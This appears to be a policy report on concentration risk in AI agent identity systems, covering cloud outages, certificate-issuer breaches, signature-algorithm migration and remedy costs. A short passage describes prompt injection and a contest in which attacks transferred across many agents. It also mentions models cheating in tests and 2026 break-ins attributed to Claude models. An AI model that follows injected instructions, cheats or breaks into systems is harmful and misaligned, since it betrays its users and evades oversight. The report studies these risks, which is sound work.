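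CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the software expected 20 input fields, but an update supplied 21, and the mismatch crashed the machines. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected less than 1% of Windows machines. But those machines belonged to hospitals, airlines and emergency call centres, so operations were cancelled and planes were grounded. Market share can therefore understate how much depends on a supplier. Customers had little control over when this kind of update arrived, and CrowdStrike has since given them more. As a precaution, firms of any size can easily send an update to a few machines first.

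The AWS outage came partly from a safeguard. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the company ran three copies of the program that updates its address records, so that updates would continue if one failed. A slow copy overwrote a new set of records with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the address record for a major database service empty. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services the outage disrupted.

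In that outage, customers of one AWS database product lost access worldwide because a defect sent their identity checks to the failing region in Virginia, but customers who used accounts stored in the database itself were unaffected. AWS's support site was designed to skip its account check if the check failed, but the check returned wrong answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Similarly, a shop prepared for its identity issuer to stop responding could still turn away every agent if the issuer wrongly reported valid IDs as invalid.

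Cloudflare's failure began in the system that estimates whether a visitor is a bot. Cloudflare (2025) writes that a database change more than doubled the number of entries in a file that normally has about 60, taking it past a limit of 200. Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software, and both used the file. The newer version crashed. The older one kept running but gave every visitor the score of a bot, so sites that block bots turned people away. Running two versions doesn't help much when both depend on the same input.

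To route around Cloudflare, customers usually had to log in and change their settings, but its login page relied on a tool that was also down. Krebs on Security (2025) urged firms that had improvised workarounds to check who had approved the changes and whether anyone planned to undo them. ThousandEyes reported that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, less than three weeks later.

### Four large outages in a week

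The cluster of incidents in November 2026 is weaker evidence. Microsoft's email failed on 11 or 12 November (sources differ), and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded US flights on the 13th. JPMorgan Chase had trouble on the 16th and Apple on the 17th. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Microsoft's outage lasted almost 24 hours and reached more than 70 countries.

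The published causes of the outages have little in common. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix, Chase a software bug and Apple an internal update. The FAA's investigation points to two sites, and a contractor had been installing a router at one of them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government found "zero" indication of a link.

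Chance explains much of the timing of large outages. Downdetector, which collects outage reports from users, counts a little more than one large outage a week. If they happened at random, a year would have one or two weeks with four or more. The past year had at least three such weeks, including Christmas week, when heavy use may strain many systems at once. Large outages have become rarer since about 2022 in Downdetector's data.

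Organisations that share no supplier may still fail in the same week if they all have to patch the same component. After AI tools found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, organisations hurried to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed that work for an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November. Agent providers would be in the same position if someone found a flaw in a widely used tool for building agents.

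### When someone breaks into an issuer

An outage at an identity issuer stops honest agents. A breach is worse, because it can also let dishonest agents through.

DigiNotar was a small Dutch company that issued web certificates, including many for the Dutch state. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates, including one that could be used to impersonate any Google site. Someone then used it to intercept traffic, mostly from Iran. Fox-IT, a security firm that investigated for the Dutch government, counted about 300,000 exposed internet addresses.

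DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but didn't tell the public. It missed the one for Google, and the attack came to light in late August after a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning. Fox-IT found that DigiNotar had kept its logs on the servers the intruder controlled, and that the logs showed signs of tampering. An issuer whose logs may have been altered can't be sure which of its IDs are false.

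Browser makers then stopped trusting all DigiNotar certificates, including those of legitimate customers. Dutch public services, including the tax office and the national login system, had to replace their certificates in a hurry. The government took over DigiNotar's operations on 3 September, and the company was bankrupt within the month. The government also got Microsoft to hold back its update in the Netherlands for about a week. Other issuers could supply replacements, but switching took time.

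Google treated Symantec, a large issuer, more gently. In 2017 it accused Symantec of failing to check tens of thousands of certificates properly, which Symantec disputed. Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015, so cutting it off overnight would have broken much of the web. Chrome phased out its certificates over more than a year, while Symantec sold the business to a rival. If one company issued most agent IDs, regulators would probably also have to delay shutting it down.

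Login providers hold a similar position inside companies. Okta manages logins for about 18,000 organisations. In autumn 2023 an intruder entered its customer support system with a password that an employee had probably saved in a personal Google account. The intruder took files belonging to 134 customers and hijacked login sessions at five of them. Okta's service never went down. Three of the five, all technology firms with security staff, spotted the intruder themselves, and one warned Okta more than two weeks before Okta announced the breach. A five-person agent provider probably would not have noticed the intrusion.

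Earlier that year, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China had obtained one of its signing keys, which let them create valid-looking logins. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024) found that they had read email at 22 organisations. The State Department discovered the theft through detailed logs that it paid extra for. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after a manual replacement caused an outage.

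Firms that handle identity documents are targets too. In June 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that login details for AU10TIX, which verified users for companies such as TikTok and X, had been online for over a year. They gave access to a system that linked to people's identity documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a customer service contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, most of whom had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age. Those users could not change their face or date of birth as they would a leaked password.

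### Replacing an algorithm in a hurry

An agent ID depends on a digital signature. The issuer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This works only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one in a reasonable time. Anyone who finds a mathematical shortcut can sign IDs in the issuer's name without breaking into its systems or leaving unusual entries in its log.

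On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the signatures on agent IDs are affected. They said the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies will move their own systems to such standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

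If an identity issuer's signature scheme were broken, an attacker could obtain the issuer's key and sign agent IDs with it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a Claude model had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system uses. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that, against a weaker version of HAWK, the attack takes a few hours and recovers the signing key, which lets the attacker sign any message.

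An issuer needs to be able to change algorithms repeatedly, because switching once may not be enough. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that separate work by Anthropic slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, including ML-DSA, which is for signatures. The method gives no practical way to break them, but Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run.

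For agent IDs, a change would go roughly as follows.

1. The issuer creates keys for the new algorithm and publishes them beside the old ones.
2. Agents carry signatures of both kinds.
3. Shops update their software to check the new kind.
4. Shops stop accepting the old kind.

An attacker can keep using forged IDs at any shop that hasn't reached step 4. Concentration helps here because a network company that checks signatures for a fifth of the web could stop accepting an algorithm for all those sites in a day, while thousands of shops with their own software might take years. The main risk with a small provider is that it wrote its own signing code and has nobody to update it.

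NSA (2026) warns that signatures built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, and tells buyers to insist on enough memory and processing power for later algorithms. Post-quantum signatures also take up more space, at least 2,420 bytes each for ML-DSA compared with 64 for common older ones. At ten actions a day, six months of ML-DSA signatures would take up about 4.4 megabytes per user. Storing them for 10 million users would cost around $10,600 a year at 2 cents per gigabyte per month, so size is no obstacle for a provider.

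In 2017 researchers found that the chips in about 750,000 Estonian ID cards generated weak keys. The government learned of this at the end of August and suspended the cards' certificates in early November. Holders could update their cards over the internet because the chips already supported another algorithm, and people with the mobile phone version of the ID could keep using it. If the chips had supported only one algorithm, the state would have had to replace every card.

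Once anyone can forge a signature, a signed record dated last year also proves little, because someone could have made it yesterday. A provider that had already published a fingerprint of a log containing the record could still show that the record existed by the publication date, as long as the fingerprinting method remained sound.

### What a register would give an attacker

Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent ministers 11 pages of objections to the planned agent code, calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous (Daily Baltic, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*, 2026). No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, though the cabinet adopted the bill a few weeks later.

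Cybernetica worried mainly about how agents prove who they are. Arne Ansper, its development manager, said that an agent would need authentication and signing as strong as those of the national ID card. A less secure agent whose owner gave it wide authority could lower the security of the whole system. A thief who can't copy someone's ID card could steal the agent's key from their laptop instead, and the register would make the thief look legitimate. The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would only help people distinguish themselves from software acting in their name. That doesn't answer the objection, since a stolen code would still link the thief's purchases to the code's owner.

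Anyone who copied the Estonian register would learn which people use agents. China's identity layer limits this risk because the police ministry holds the names and the State Information Center holds the links to agents. If each had a 1% chance of a breach in a given year and the breaches were independent, both would be breached in only one year in 10,000, but at least one would be breached in about one year in 50. The two bodies belong to the same government and may share contractors or software, which would make a double breach more likely.

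Police data do leak. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered Shanghai police records that they said covered a billion people. Those records came from a different system than the new identity service. A similar leak from the ministry would expose names but not who owned which agent.

The split offers less protection against other attacks. He and colleagues note that the user holds both halves while linking an agent, so malicious software on the user's computer might collect them then without breaching either agency. Within any one service, all of an agent's signed calls carry the same identifier, so a shop can build a history of the agent's behaviour. A shop that delivers goods also already knows the customer's address. He and colleagues also argue that compelling two agencies leaves paperwork at both, which a purely mathematical split might not.

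### Many providers, few models

If a thousand agent providers rent their models from three companies, they have at most three kinds of model between them, and those three are more alike than one might expect from competing companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

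Models from the same maker or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also tended to make similar mistakes, even when they came from different makers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend, and found that models used as judges favour answers from models that resemble them. A second agent that checks the first therefore protects a user less than an independent checker would. Both studies are more than a year old and used test questions, so they don't measure how today's agents fail when they spend money or change files.

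There is evidence that agents can fail together under one kind of attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. One malicious page could therefore mislead agents from many providers on the same day.

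The choice of model still matters for some kinds of misconduct, since cheating rates differed greatly between models in Gray Swan's tests. A provider that can switch models also has some protection if one maker's service goes down or someone finds a flaw in its latest release.

### Remedies and what they cost

If services accept IDs from either of two issuers, they can keep working when one has an outage, but a forged ID from either will also get in, so the market is only as secure as its weaker issuer. The web had this problem in 2011, when browsers would accept a Google certificate from a small Dutch company that Google had never dealt with. Since 2018, Chrome has required issuers to record new certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can spot a false one. Agent IDs could use similar logs, though these would reveal something about how many agents each operator runs.

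A shop that keeps a copy of the issuer's public key can check signatures while the issuer is down. It can't learn that the issuer has just revoked an ID, so issuers usually make IDs expire quickly. If an ID lasts 48 hours and the provider's software renews it every day, each agent has at least 24 hours left when an outage begins, which is longer than the AWS or Cloudflare outage lasted. However, a thief could use a stolen ID for up to two days at a shop that didn't check for revocation. Similarly, during Cloudflare's outage, new logins to its access service failed, but people who had already logged in could keep working.

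**Short log retention.** Logs that a provider has deleted can't leak. A thief would find about a sixth as much on each user under a 30-day limit as under a six-month limit. But one of the break-ins by Claude models in 2026 went unnoticed for about seven months, so a provider that deleted its logs at the EU's six-month minimum would have had no record of it left to search. As a compromise, the provider could delete the contents of its logs and keep their fingerprints, which take up almost no space. It could then confirm that a copy held by a customer or shop was genuine. Providers could also delete passport images once the identity check is complete and keep only the result. US banks have to keep identity records for five years after an account closes, and a mandate that copied this rule would prevent that.

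A provider can split custody of its records by letting a verification firm hold customers' names while it holds the logs under reference numbers. Someone who broke into the provider would get logs without names, although the entries might still identify the customer. A five-person company can't get this protection from two databases of its own, because the same employee would probably have the passwords to both. It needs an outside firm, which then becomes the more attractive target.

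The costs can be estimated with the assumptions from the earlier example, in which a provider with 1,000 users paid a vendor about $52 per user for compliance. Adding a second issuer would mean repeating the connection work and the identity check. The estimate also assumes that an engineer would need a month to adapt an agent to a second model and test it.

| Remedy | Extra first-year cost per user, with 1,000 users | Who else has to act |
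|---|---|---|
| Second issuer | $6.50 | Shops must accept both |
| Short-lived IDs and local checks | Almost nothing | Issuers and shops |
| Short log retention | None, and a small saving | Lawmakers, where a minimum applies |
| Split custody through a vendor | None, if the vendor already checks users | The vendor must keep names apart from logs |
| Second model | About $17 | Nobody |

A small provider could easily afford short-lived IDs, short retention and a vendor that holds the names. Adding a second issuer and a second model would raise its compliance bill by about 45%. Nearly all of that increase is fixed cost, so a law that made every provider buy both would favour large ones. It would be cheaper for newcomers if the law instead required issuers to offer short-lived IDs in a common format and shops to accept more than one issuer. A small provider would then need a second issuer only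 if its customers couldn't tolerate an outage longer than a day.
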